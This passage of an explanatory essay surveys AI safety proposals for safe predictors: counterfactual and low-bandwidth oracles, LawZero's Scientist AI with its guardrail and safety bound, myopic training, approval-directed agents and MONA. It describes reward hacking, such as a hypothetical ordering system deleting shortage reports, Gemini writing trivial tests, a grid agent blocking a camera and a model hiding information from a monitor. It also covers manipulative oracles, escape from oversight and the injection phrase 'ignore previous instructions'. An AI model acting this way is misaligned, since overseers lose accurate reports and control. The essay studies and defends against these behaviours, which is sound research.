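The last method can do harm without any incentive. Suppose that after a bad month, the predictor forecasts a 40% risk. The wards hoard, shortages follow on 80% of days, and the next refit raises the forecast to 80%, where it stays. The predictor is now performatively stable, meaning that no other predictor would have a lower error on the data that this one's forecasts have produced. Oesterheld and colleagues show that judging forecasts by this standard rewards fixed points and so removes the advantage of misreporting, but the standard does not favour the 5% forecast over the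 80% one.

### Answers scored when nobody reads them

One way to remove the incentive is to score only answers that cannot influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed this idea into a design called the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence and maximises its reward, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it and let it collect the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer.

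Before anyone reads a counterfactual oracle's answer, a random draw determines whether to hide it. This happens rarely, and the designers call it an erasure. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The formula is

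reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Manipulative answers earn nothing, because the oracle can be rewarded only when it has no readers to manipulate. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

In the hoarding example, the wards would not hoard without an announcement, so the oracle answers 5%. That forecast remains accurate after the hospital announces it. In the borrowing example, staff would not borrow boxes without seeing a forecast, so the oracle answers 60%. When the hospital publishes this forecast, staff borrow boxes and the risk falls to 5%. The 60% forecast is therefore wrong, though it gave the hospital the warning it needed.

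Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6, for example, earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from erasures, the cases in which its forecast was not published. Its error fell to zero in those cases but never on published forecasts, because it was predicting what each company would have earned without one. A published forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have been accurate, but only because it would have raised the profit from 6 to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

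The design works only if an automatic system can check the answer and the oracle cannot manipulate that system. During an erasure, people must also take the action that the question is about. For example, a forecast of whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors give the treatment when they cannot see the forecast. The hospital has the same difficulty with its four forecasts, because it can place only one order each evening. If it picks the order at random during erasures, it will sometimes order nothing and run a 30% risk of a shortage. If it uses the old reorder rule instead, it will never test the orders that rule would not place.

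Staff must also not run the program again when an answer is missing. If they did, the first oracle could predict that they would read the second answer, and its forecast would then describe a world influenced by that answer. Learning would also be slow. With an erasure on one evening in a hundred, the hospital would score about four forecasts a year, so the predictor would have to learn mostly from old records.

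Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only select from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits what the oracle can do but doesn't remove any goal it has. Because people read the answers, a prediction that a stock will rise can still make it rise. The oracle must also maximize only its reward for the current answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer could do the same together, unless people can check and score the first answer before they ask the second question.

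Both designs are meant to make a possibly hostile system safe to consult. Bengio and colleagues contrast this older work with LawZero's plan to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences at all. For performative questions, Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking how likely an event would be if the predictor answered q, and repeating this for different values of q. In the hoarding example, a correct predictor would return 5% for q = 5%, 80% for q = 50% and 80% for q = 80%. Ordinary code could then find the two fixed points, 5% and 80%, without leaving the choice between them to the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

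Something still has to choose between 5% and 80%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could ignore consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the less certain forecast, the hospital would announce 80% and cause the hoarding, so a choice that ignores consequences can still cause harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of performative prediction, describes a similar dilemma. Trying to suppress the influence of forecasts may lose the benefits of that influence, but using it may let values shape the models and make them less credible.

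The hospital could keep the predictor neutral and add a line to the rule that selects whichever accurate forecast has the lowest risk. Staff could read and debate that line, as they can the 2% threshold. But the rule would then be choosing what to tell the wards based on how they will react, whereas before it only ordered boxes.

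## Scientist AI: training a predictor to have no stake in outcomes

LawZero wants to choose the training data and training signal for its predictor, the Scientist AI, so that the predictor is unlikely to acquire preferences about outcomes. This is an alternative to containing an oracle that may be hostile.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed the design in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal that June with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues explains the design in non-technical terms. The safety case that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 states formal requirements for the design and derives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

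The Scientist AI is designed to counter two sources of unwanted goals that Bengio describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so they reproduce those goals too. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour completes tasks or pleases human raters, who can be flattered or deceived. The Scientist AI's training text is rewritten so that the predictor explains what people say instead of imitating it, and its training excludes any reward for the effects of an answer.

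### From claims to probabilities

A language model trained on the sentence "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes more likely to write such sentences. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Almost everything else, even a greeting like "Hello!", enters as a communication act, a record of who said what, where and when.

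The truth of each claim becomes a latent variable, which is something the data do not state and the predictor has to infer. Whenever a record says that source S claimed X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Suppose the supply of a drug fails in 10% of months. The supplier warns of a failure in 80% of the months when one is coming, and in 10% of the others. After a warning, the probability of a failure is

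(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

If a second supplier with the same track record independently gives the same warning, the probability rises to 88%, but it stays at 47% if the second supplier only repeated the first one's announcement. The records therefore need to preserve the source of each claim.

The result of such a calculation is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement once the data have been taken into account. The predictor's target is the posterior for every statement that someone might ask about:

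P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context supplied with the query, and D_n is the dataset of n records. The prior, P_0, assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world before any data, and gives higher probability to those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it. Training reduces a loss that reaches zero only when the network gives the posterior probability for every query.

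Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its target depends only on the prior and the data, not on what would happen if people heard the answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the predictor may approximate the target poorly.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn facts about the world, and not just habits of speech, because facts explain more of the data. If a compound is toxic, that fact explains warnings by many writers in many languages. But outside mathematics and science, the data would contain few statements marked as facts, so the network would have to learn what "X is true" means mainly from people's claims. It might learn "experts would say X" instead, and the error would be hard to notice where experts are usually right. They treat learning the right meaning as an assumption to test, for example by checking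 whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and contradictions.

Bengio and colleagues also specify what contextualization must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. Deciding what to record as fact can be difficult. When the pharmacy's scanner deducts three boxes for every one that leaves, recording "13 boxes are on the shelves" would give the predictor a false fact, whereas recording "the scanner reported 13 boxes" would let it account for a possible fault. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people, although Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments on one could provide evidence about the approach.

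### Reasons and a guardrail

The predictor can answer a query directly or with the help of a second network, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes statements that might account for the situation, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is and what follows from it. Suppose recorded stock is falling fast, and the Explainer proposes "an epidemic has begun" and "the scanner is faulty". If the predictor gives the epidemic a probability of 20%, with a 60% risk of a shortage, and the faulty scanner a probability of 80%, with a 2% risk, the overall risk is

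0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% = 13.6%

Staff can read the proposed reasons along with the number. During training, the loss penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other, so a plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion should score badly.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold checks it against a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event in ordinary language. The scaffold then asks the predictor how likely that event is if it releases the answer, and how likely if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two on a scale of log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)):

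added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold returns "no prediction" instead of the answer.

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will and a 30% chance that telling the user will lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. The guardrail measures how much the answer adds to the risk, rather than how dangerous the subject is. If the risk without the answer were 1%, releasing it would add about 3.75 to the log-odds of harm, which multiplies the odds by 42. If the risk were already 29%, perhaps because the user had other sources, the answer would add only 0.05, and the guardrail might allow it.

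This rule works only if withholding an answer is safe, but a pharmacy that receives no forecast still has to order something. The pharmacy would need a default, such as the old reorder rule, and the guardrail would have to compare each proposed order with that default. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

If training works as intended, the predictor lacks the first four agent properties. It may forecast events decades ahead, but it gives no weight to whether they happen, and it keeps no memory between queries that could hold a goal. It can only output probabilities. The guardrail restores one property because it chooses what to release based on the expected outcome. People can inspect its explicit criterion for that choice, but the probabilities it relies on come from a network they cannot fully read.

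### Which training signals the design forbids

Informally, consequence invariance requires that training never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This requirement covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. The table applies it to the pharmacy's predictor.

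| Practice | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Score forecasts against a fixed set of old records | Yes |
| Train the predictor to say what would follow if the hospital announced a 40% risk | Yes |
| Reward forecasts that staff rate as helpful | No |
| Reward the predictor for each day without a shortage | No |
| Keep the saved version that made the smallest errors in use | No |
| Add observed outcomes to the data for a later training run | Yes |

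Choosing the version with the smallest errors in use is banned because it would favour self-fulfilling forecasts, like the announcement that makes the wards hoard, even though a careful engineer would normally choose this way. LawZero compares such forecasting to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match.

Allowing a predictor to be retrained on later outcomes means that feedback can still make a mistaken forecast self-fulfilling. It also requires discipline from the developer. If LawZero built several generations of predictors and kept the designs whose forecasts had the most welcome effects, it would gradually reintroduce the forbidden selection of predictors by their effects.

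An informal rule may miss a signal that nobody recognises, so Bengio and colleagues add a mathematical version based on symmetry. They consider ways of rearranging possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same probability to a statement and its rearranged counterpart.

One of their examples is a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. The published forecast of a step to the right sets the actual chance of that step, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any forecast between those limits is accurate. A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right of 10. It would steer the marker to 10 and hold it near there without making a miscalibrated forecast.

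Consequence invariance rules this predictor out. Swapping left and right changes neither the past nor the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror images alike. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a step to the right at position 5, it must forecast a 75% chance of a step to the left at −5, which leads away from 10. But a predictor that always steers the marker towards 0 is consequence invariant, because 0 is its own mirror image.

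The formal property therefore blocks steering only where the possible futures have symmetries of this kind, but a full storeroom and an empty one are seldom mirror images. Bengio and colleagues call this limitation a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but a partly trained network will make lopsided errors, so they require only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike. They concede that this is difficult to verify from behaviour, and that exactly how the informal rule relates to the formal one has yet to be worked out.

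### A bound on dangerous predictors

A network trained without a reward for steering might still steer. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm takes coordination. To help a system escape human oversight, for example, a predictor would have to rate many dangerous steps as safe, and these false judgments would have to fit together, which random errors would almost never do. A training signal that rewarded progress towards the harm could produce such a predictor, but consequence invariance excludes that signal.

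To make this precise, they call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no predictions at all. They then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors whose answers are about equally far from the posterior overall. The main theorem says that, at every step of training,

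chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the highest proportion of dangerous networks among the randomly initialised networks in any one loss band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the proportion of dangerous predictors within any band. After training, the dangerous proportion in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall proportion is subject to the same limit because it is an average over the bands.

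Bengio and colleagues give no value for either factor. The table shows what would follow if R_shell were one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹².

| Enrichment by training (C_bad) | Upper bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹¹ | 0.1 |
| 10¹² | 1 (no guarantee) |

An enrichment of 10¹¹ is plausible because training routinely finds networks far rarer than one in a trillion. Almost no random network forecasts well, but training finds one that does because the loss rewards each small improvement. The rarity of a bad property protects against it only if training does not select for it, directly or indirectly. The safety case therefore depends on keeping C_bad small.

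Consequence invariance removes the direct route to a large C_bad, but an indirect route remains. Training responds to features of a network such as its gradients (the directions in which small changes would reduce the loss), and these may happen to correlate with danger. For instance, networks with a general planning procedure might be quicker to learn to forecast human behaviour and also be dangerous more often. Training would then favour dangerous predictors without rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues reasonably expect such correlations to be weak, because nothing that training responds to labels a predictor as dangerous, but they do not measure them.

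They also offer a fallback that does not depend on C_bad. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so it will eventually be safe behind the guardrail if the posterior is. But all training stops before that point, and the fallback gives no assurance about the resulting predictor. It also assumes that the guardrail works over a whole deployment, although the threshold applies to one answer at a time. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. A real deployment would also need a limit on total risk.

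### Errors that occur together

The argument that R_shell is tiny depends on errors being largely independent. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that to cause severe harm, the predictor must misjudge 100 critical moments in conversations with each of 100 users, and that 1% of predictors would make any given misjudgment. If the 10,000 misjudgments were independent, the proportion of predictors that make them all would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

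A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so its errors are not independent. One misconception, such as the belief that people who write calmly are not at risk, could produce thousands of misjudgments. If 1% of predictors had that misconception and it caused all 10,000 misjudgments, 1% of predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation that assumes independence is only a heuristic, and their theorem does not use it.

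The paper's appendix uses a geometric argument instead. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each possible query. In the simplest case, all directions are equally likely. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 dimensions matter for the harm, so that on average they account for 1% of the total squared error. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 2%, the appendix's formula implies that the proportion of predictors that are dangerous is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

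This extreme rarity depends on the number of independent dimensions. With 100 dimensions, one of which matters, the average share is still 1%, but the same formula gives a limit of 0.82, which is almost no protection. Shared weights could reduce a million queries to far fewer independent dimensions. Bengio and colleagues note that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss, so they require training to give appreciable weight to questions about harm.

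They also reply that a broad misconception would cause many errors and so move the predictor to a band with a higher loss. That helps in the appendix's refined bound, which weights each band by the chance that training ends there, but not in the main theorem, because R_shell is the highest proportion in any band, including those with a high loss.

### Self-modelling and hidden knowledge

A capable predictor's forecasts affect the events it predicts, so it will have to model itself, and it might then learn to steer those events. Bengio and colleagues respond by treating each published forecast as an intervention, a value the scaffold sets from outside. No training signal passes back through that value, and the dataset is fixed, so training doesn't reward the predictor for influencing future data.

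These measures remove the incentive to steer, but a network could still develop an inner optimiser, an internal search for outputs that achieve some objective, even if it was never rewarded for that objective. The lack of memory between queries makes a long plan harder to carry out but not impossible, because the scaffold may include earlier queries in the context, and a network with fixed weights can respond consistently to similar situations.

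A network may also contain information that does not appear in its answers. AI safety researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by having the Explainer put its reasons into words and the predictor assign each one a probability. If a strategic actor were the best explanation of the data, that explanation should appear among the reasons. Bengio and colleagues concede that some internal representations may have no verbal equivalent and so might never appear there.

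They answer both objections by arguing that a hidden optimiser, or hidden knowledge, becomes dangerous only if it produces coordinated errors about harm. A predictor that makes such errors already belongs to the dangerous set, and the bound limits how often training produces one. This argument is logically sound, but it depends on C_bad and R_shell being small.

A sceptic can therefore say that the theorem assumes what it sets out to prove, since its condition is that training does not concentrate on dangerous predictors and its conclusion is that training seldom produces them. Bengio and colleagues largely accept the point, describing the theorem as algebraic once its condition on enrichment is granted. The condition requires only that C_bad be finite, and a finite value can still be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. LawZero's announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts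 but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), reports that the chance of a dangerous predictor is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, and this result depends mostly on those conditions.

The theorem is still useful because it separates two claims that researchers can investigate. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. If researchers found many, R_shell could not be small, though failing to find any would prove little. They also suggest choosing a harmless failure to stand in for the dangerous one, then testing whether gradients and other features available to training can identify networks that fail that way. If so, C_bad may be large.

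### Risks outside the safety case

The bound covers only the danger that the predictor itself behaves as if it had a hidden goal. It does not cover people using honest answers to cause harm, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as a forecast of demand that is too low because the training data included no epidemic. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, so a predictor can count as safe and still cause harm if the data contain no evidence of a hazard.

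The bound also doesn't apply to adversarial queries, although Bengio and colleagues expect the design to resist some of them. Contextualization would turn "ignore previous instructions" into the fact that somebody wrote those words, so the predictor wouldn't treat them as a command. An attacker might still corrupt the training data or the program that contextualizes it. Nor does the bound apply to agents built on top of the predictor, or to groups of predictors that interact, as when several hospitals' predictors forecast one another's orders.

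The exclusion of agents matters because, according to Be Giant, the Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' agents, such as Claude and Gemini. In the hospital, the planner might propose a message asking wards to postpone their requests. The scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that a patient goes without the drug if the message is sent and if it is not, and would block the message if the difference were too large. The guardrail would narrow the planner's range of actions but leave its goal, its horizon and its search for the best plan unchanged.

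A planner that searches for ways to raise its score may also find the guardrail's errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. If the planner submits a thousand unrelated harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes rises from 0.1% to 63%. The planner may also exploit flaws in the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. LawZero is working on extending the design to agents, which raises further disputes about whether a safe component makes the whole system safe.

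### The state of the experiments

No test of a trained Scientist AI has come to light in LawZero's publications since July 2026. LawZero's research page listed none as of 25 November 2026, but it also omitted the July safety case, so it may be incomplete. The page does describe one experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by blanking out part of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy.

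This result matters for the safety case because some developers use dropout, which blanks out activity in the same way during training. A model that can detect dropout might be able to tell training from use, and such a predictor could in principle answer accurately in training and differently afterwards. The experiment does not show that any model does this, and the models tested were not built to LawZero's design.

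On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components of the Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

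## Training on short horizons and on approval

LawZero's design excludes the effects of an answer from training. A milder approach, which researchers call myopic training, uses reinforcement learning but rewards a system only for the immediate effects of its actions. This removes the reward for both long schemes and sensible preparation, so most proposals also have a person judge each action to supply the missing foresight.

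### Rewarding only the next step

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that each action maximises the expected value of

immediate reward + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

where γ is the discount rate. Myopic training keeps only the first term, which is the same as setting γ to 0:

immediate reward

Suppose the hospital trains its ordering system by reinforcement learning. The system earns one point for each day without a reported shortage and loses 0.05 points for each delivery or message. On Friday evening, 45 boxes are in stock. The supplier can deliver on Saturday morning but not on Sunday or Monday. A day's demand never exceeds 40 boxes, so the stock is certain to last through Saturday. But the wards use about 45 boxes in three days, so they have a roughly even chance of running short on Monday.

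The system could order 55 boxes and fill the storeroom. It could also ask the wards to send their shortage reports to an inbox it controls, and delete the reports later. The table compares both actions with doing nothing and counts later points in full (γ = 1).

| Action on Friday evening | Effect on Saturday's score | Effect on later scores | Ordinary total | Myopic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
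| Order 55 boxes | −0.05 | +0.50 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Ask for control of the reports | −0.05 | +1.50 | +1.45 | −0.05 |

Ordinary training rewards the system for preventing Monday's shortage on the wards, and rewards it more for tampering with the reports. Myopic training discourages both actions, so the system leaves the reports alone but also lets the wards run short.

Myopic training affects two of the five agent properties. It shortens the planning horizon and stops rewarding the pursuit of a goal from one day to the next. The system still chooses by expected outcomes, though only immediate ones, and still takes the highest-scoring action from as many options as before.

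### Choosing what an overseer would approve

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to get foresight from a system without giving it a goal of its own. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the overseer is the hospital's head pharmacist, the system orders 55 boxes on Friday because she would want it to, and it doesn't ask for the reports, because she would object.

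Christiano expected such a system to fail more gently than one with the wrong goal. If the pharmacist rates actions carelessly, the system places mediocre orders, whereas a planner with a flawed score can score higher by hiding the flaw from her. She can also approve changes to the system, so its designers do not have to get everything right at the start. The drawback is that the system takes only actions that look good to her. At chess, it would play the moves its overseer considers good, even if it could find better ones.

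The overseer also has to choose the rating scale carefully. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. The overseer could prevent this by rating a needless detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, which gives the detour the higher expected rating.

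*Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), following an earlier analysis by Abram Demski, distinguishes systems that consult the overseer's present judgement from systems that try to earn a good rating later. A system that maximises its eventual rating has a reason to deceive or manipulate the overseer. Submitting plans to her current judgement removes that reason, because she would reject a plan to brainwash her even if it would leave her pleased afterwards.

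The post describes two unsolved problems. First, a capable system may consider billions of plans, far too many for a person to check, so it needs a learned model of the overseer, and that model will sometimes be wrong. Second, the overseer has to understand a plan to judge it, which limits the system in fields she knows little about. A wide enough search may also find a plan whose description alone misleads her.

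The post offers human pride as evidence that the idea can work. People who take pride in their honesty often refuse to trick someone they admire, even when the trick would win that person's praise. This shows that such a motive is possible, but the post does not claim to have a method for training it into a machine.

A system trained on approval bases its choices directly on the rating it expects from its overseer rather than on expected outcomes, because the overseer thinks about the outcomes and decides how far ahead to look. The system still maximises that expected rating, and its range of actions stays the same.

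### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that pursues outcomes, but only inside one room. Their boxed myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

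The agent maximises only the total reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards are final, so power over the outside world would not increase them. The agent can plan within a conversation because its horizon is a whole episode instead of a single step. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that the agent can learn from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rarer over time, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

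One loophole in the design is that the agent might come to believe its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room that would change that number. To close the loophole, the design makes the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict events during an episode. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory it may use and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, each extra unit of memory halves the weight.

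The safety result depends on this penalising dangerous models, which are those in which the agent's current actions affect the outside world and, through it, the current rewards. It assumes that any dangerous model that predicts accurately enough needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model, which doesn't have to track the outside world until the door opens. This is plausible, because tracking a room and its surroundings takes more memory than tracking the room alone. The direct evidence is slight. Among the better programs on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

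Given the assumption, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The guarantee does not cover the period before that, when the agent may still hold dangerous beliefs. Nobody could build the agent as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The agent can also still give the operator a convincing wrong answer, since its reward depends on what the operator believes during the episode.

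The sealed room shortens the agent's horizon, confines its goal to one episode, and limits its actions to text on a screen. The agent still compares actions by their expected outcomes and picks the best. A hospital could use such an agent to discuss an ordering policy, but not to place orders, because orders take effect outside the room.

### Immediate reward plus approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn these ideas into a training method for neural networks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each action, training maximises

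immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without observing what it leads to. In a 2025 interview with the podcast AXRP, David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, explained that the immediate reward mostly evaluates outcomes. This reward is therefore often zero for intermediate steps, so approval has to guide them.

In the pharmacy, the head pharmacist knows about the weekend closure and estimates that ordering 55 boxes is worth 0.40 points later. She sees no benefit in sending shortage reports to a new inbox, so she gives that action 0. The totals are +0.35 for the order and −0.05 for the message, and the system learns to place the order and leave the reports alone. This works even if she doesn't recognise the message as the start of a trick, as long as she sees no good reason for it.

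The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a high score depends on at least two steps that achieve nothing separately. For example, a system gains nothing from controlling an inbox unless it later deletes reports, and it can't delete them without controlling the inbox. Approval can come from human ratings, a written formula or another model. It can even come from a long research project, because training can wait for the result.

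The paper's main theorem identifies the variables a system has an incentive to control, meaning those it could set directly to get a higher score. Under ordinary training, a system choosing an action at step i has an incentive to control the state of the world and the reward at that step and every later one. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state at step i, the immediate reward and the approval.

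The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The system has an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state to a later reward. MONA scores each action without counting later rewards, so those paths create no incentive to control later states.

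Farquhar and colleagues also show that MONA can produce far-sighted behaviour. If approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the action, a perfectly trained system earns at least as much as the expert. If approval equals the reward the best possible policy would go on to earn, the system learns an optimal policy. The second result is only partly reassuring, because an optimal policy exploits any flaw in the reward. An overseer who based her approval on a perfect prediction of the number of *reported* shortages would approve of taking over the inbox, so she has to judge whether an action is useful rather than how well it will score.

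MONA therefore shortens the horizon over which strategies are optimised in training, and relies on the overseer's foresight to account for later consequences. The system still chooses actions to maximise the sum of its scores for immediate outcomes and approval, and it has the same range of actions. Training gives it no incentive to keep a goal from one step to the next, beyond what the overseer encourages.

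### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the test-writing experiment, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, to solve programming problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote ten test cases, each an input with the correct output, and another model scored them for validity and correctness. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem, so Gemini could cheat by writing correct tests that were too easy.

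The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. They trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the program later earned. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve its performance.

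After about 500 training steps, the ordinary method had taught the model to cheat. When asked to sort a list, the model wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as input. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA model sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary model on the training reward but higher on thorough tests that neither model had seen. Both models had tried cheating during training, but only the ordinary method reinforced it.

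Signs of the problem appeared before it showed in the scores. After 300 to 400 steps, both models wrote reasonable programs to capitalise the first and last letters of each word. But the ordinary model tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

In a separate experiment on loan applications, a model given ordinary training learned to hide information from a monitor and use it in its own later decision, while a model trained with MONA did not.

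Camera Dropbox is a simpler test on a four-by-four grid. The system should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. A camera watches the hole and ends the attempt once it detects a box going in. The system can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole.

The researchers based approval for each action on how well a policy that behaved as intended would do afterward. With an exact planning method, a horizon of one step never led to camera-blocking, while longer horizons made it more common. They also trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged ten trials of each method. Networks trained with ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while those trained with PPO and MONA learned to push in one box. MONA also corrected networks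 that already blocked the camera when training began, so it can remove the behavior as well as keep a system from discovering it.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With less accurate approval, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a horizon that gave good performance without cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more moves, longer horizons were safe. But a designer who does not know what tricks are possible cannot tell which horizons are safe.

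These experiments show that the mechanism works when a trick takes several steps and the overseer's judgement is at least roughly right. The camera test made the overseer's job unrealistically easy, because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and a hospital with such a policy would not need to train another.

### When approval comes from outcomes

One way to try to make approval more accurate is to check what happens next. The DeepMind team did this in the loan task by having a separate, frozen copy of the model finish the task after each first step, and using its result as approval. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own future behaviour, but it learned to influence the frozen copy, and the hidden signals returned.

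The benefit disappeared because approval now rewarded whatever led to a high score, whether or not anyone understood why. Suppose the head pharmacist waits until the end of the year and bases her approval of Friday's actions on the number of reported shortages. Her approval then works like the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the message about the inbox earns 1.5 points again.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval, from the least to the most dependent on outcomes. The table applies them to the pharmacy.

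| How the pharmacist scores Friday's action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| She predicts how well she could carry on from there herself | She rejects good plans that she could not carry out |
| She predicts how useful it will be if the system carries on | She rejects good plans whose benefit she cannot see |
| She asks better forecasters to predict the score | They may foresee the deleted reports and count them as success |
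| She carries on herself in a simulation and counts reported shortages | The system may nudge her into completing a trick |
| She lets the system carry on in a simulation | Any trick that works in the simulation earns approval |
| She waits for the real result | The method is the same as ordinary training |

According to the paper, the second approach is likely to be right in many cases, and the paper's main experiments with language models used approval of that kind. The paper does not determine the best balance for realistic work.

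### A reproduction with learned approval

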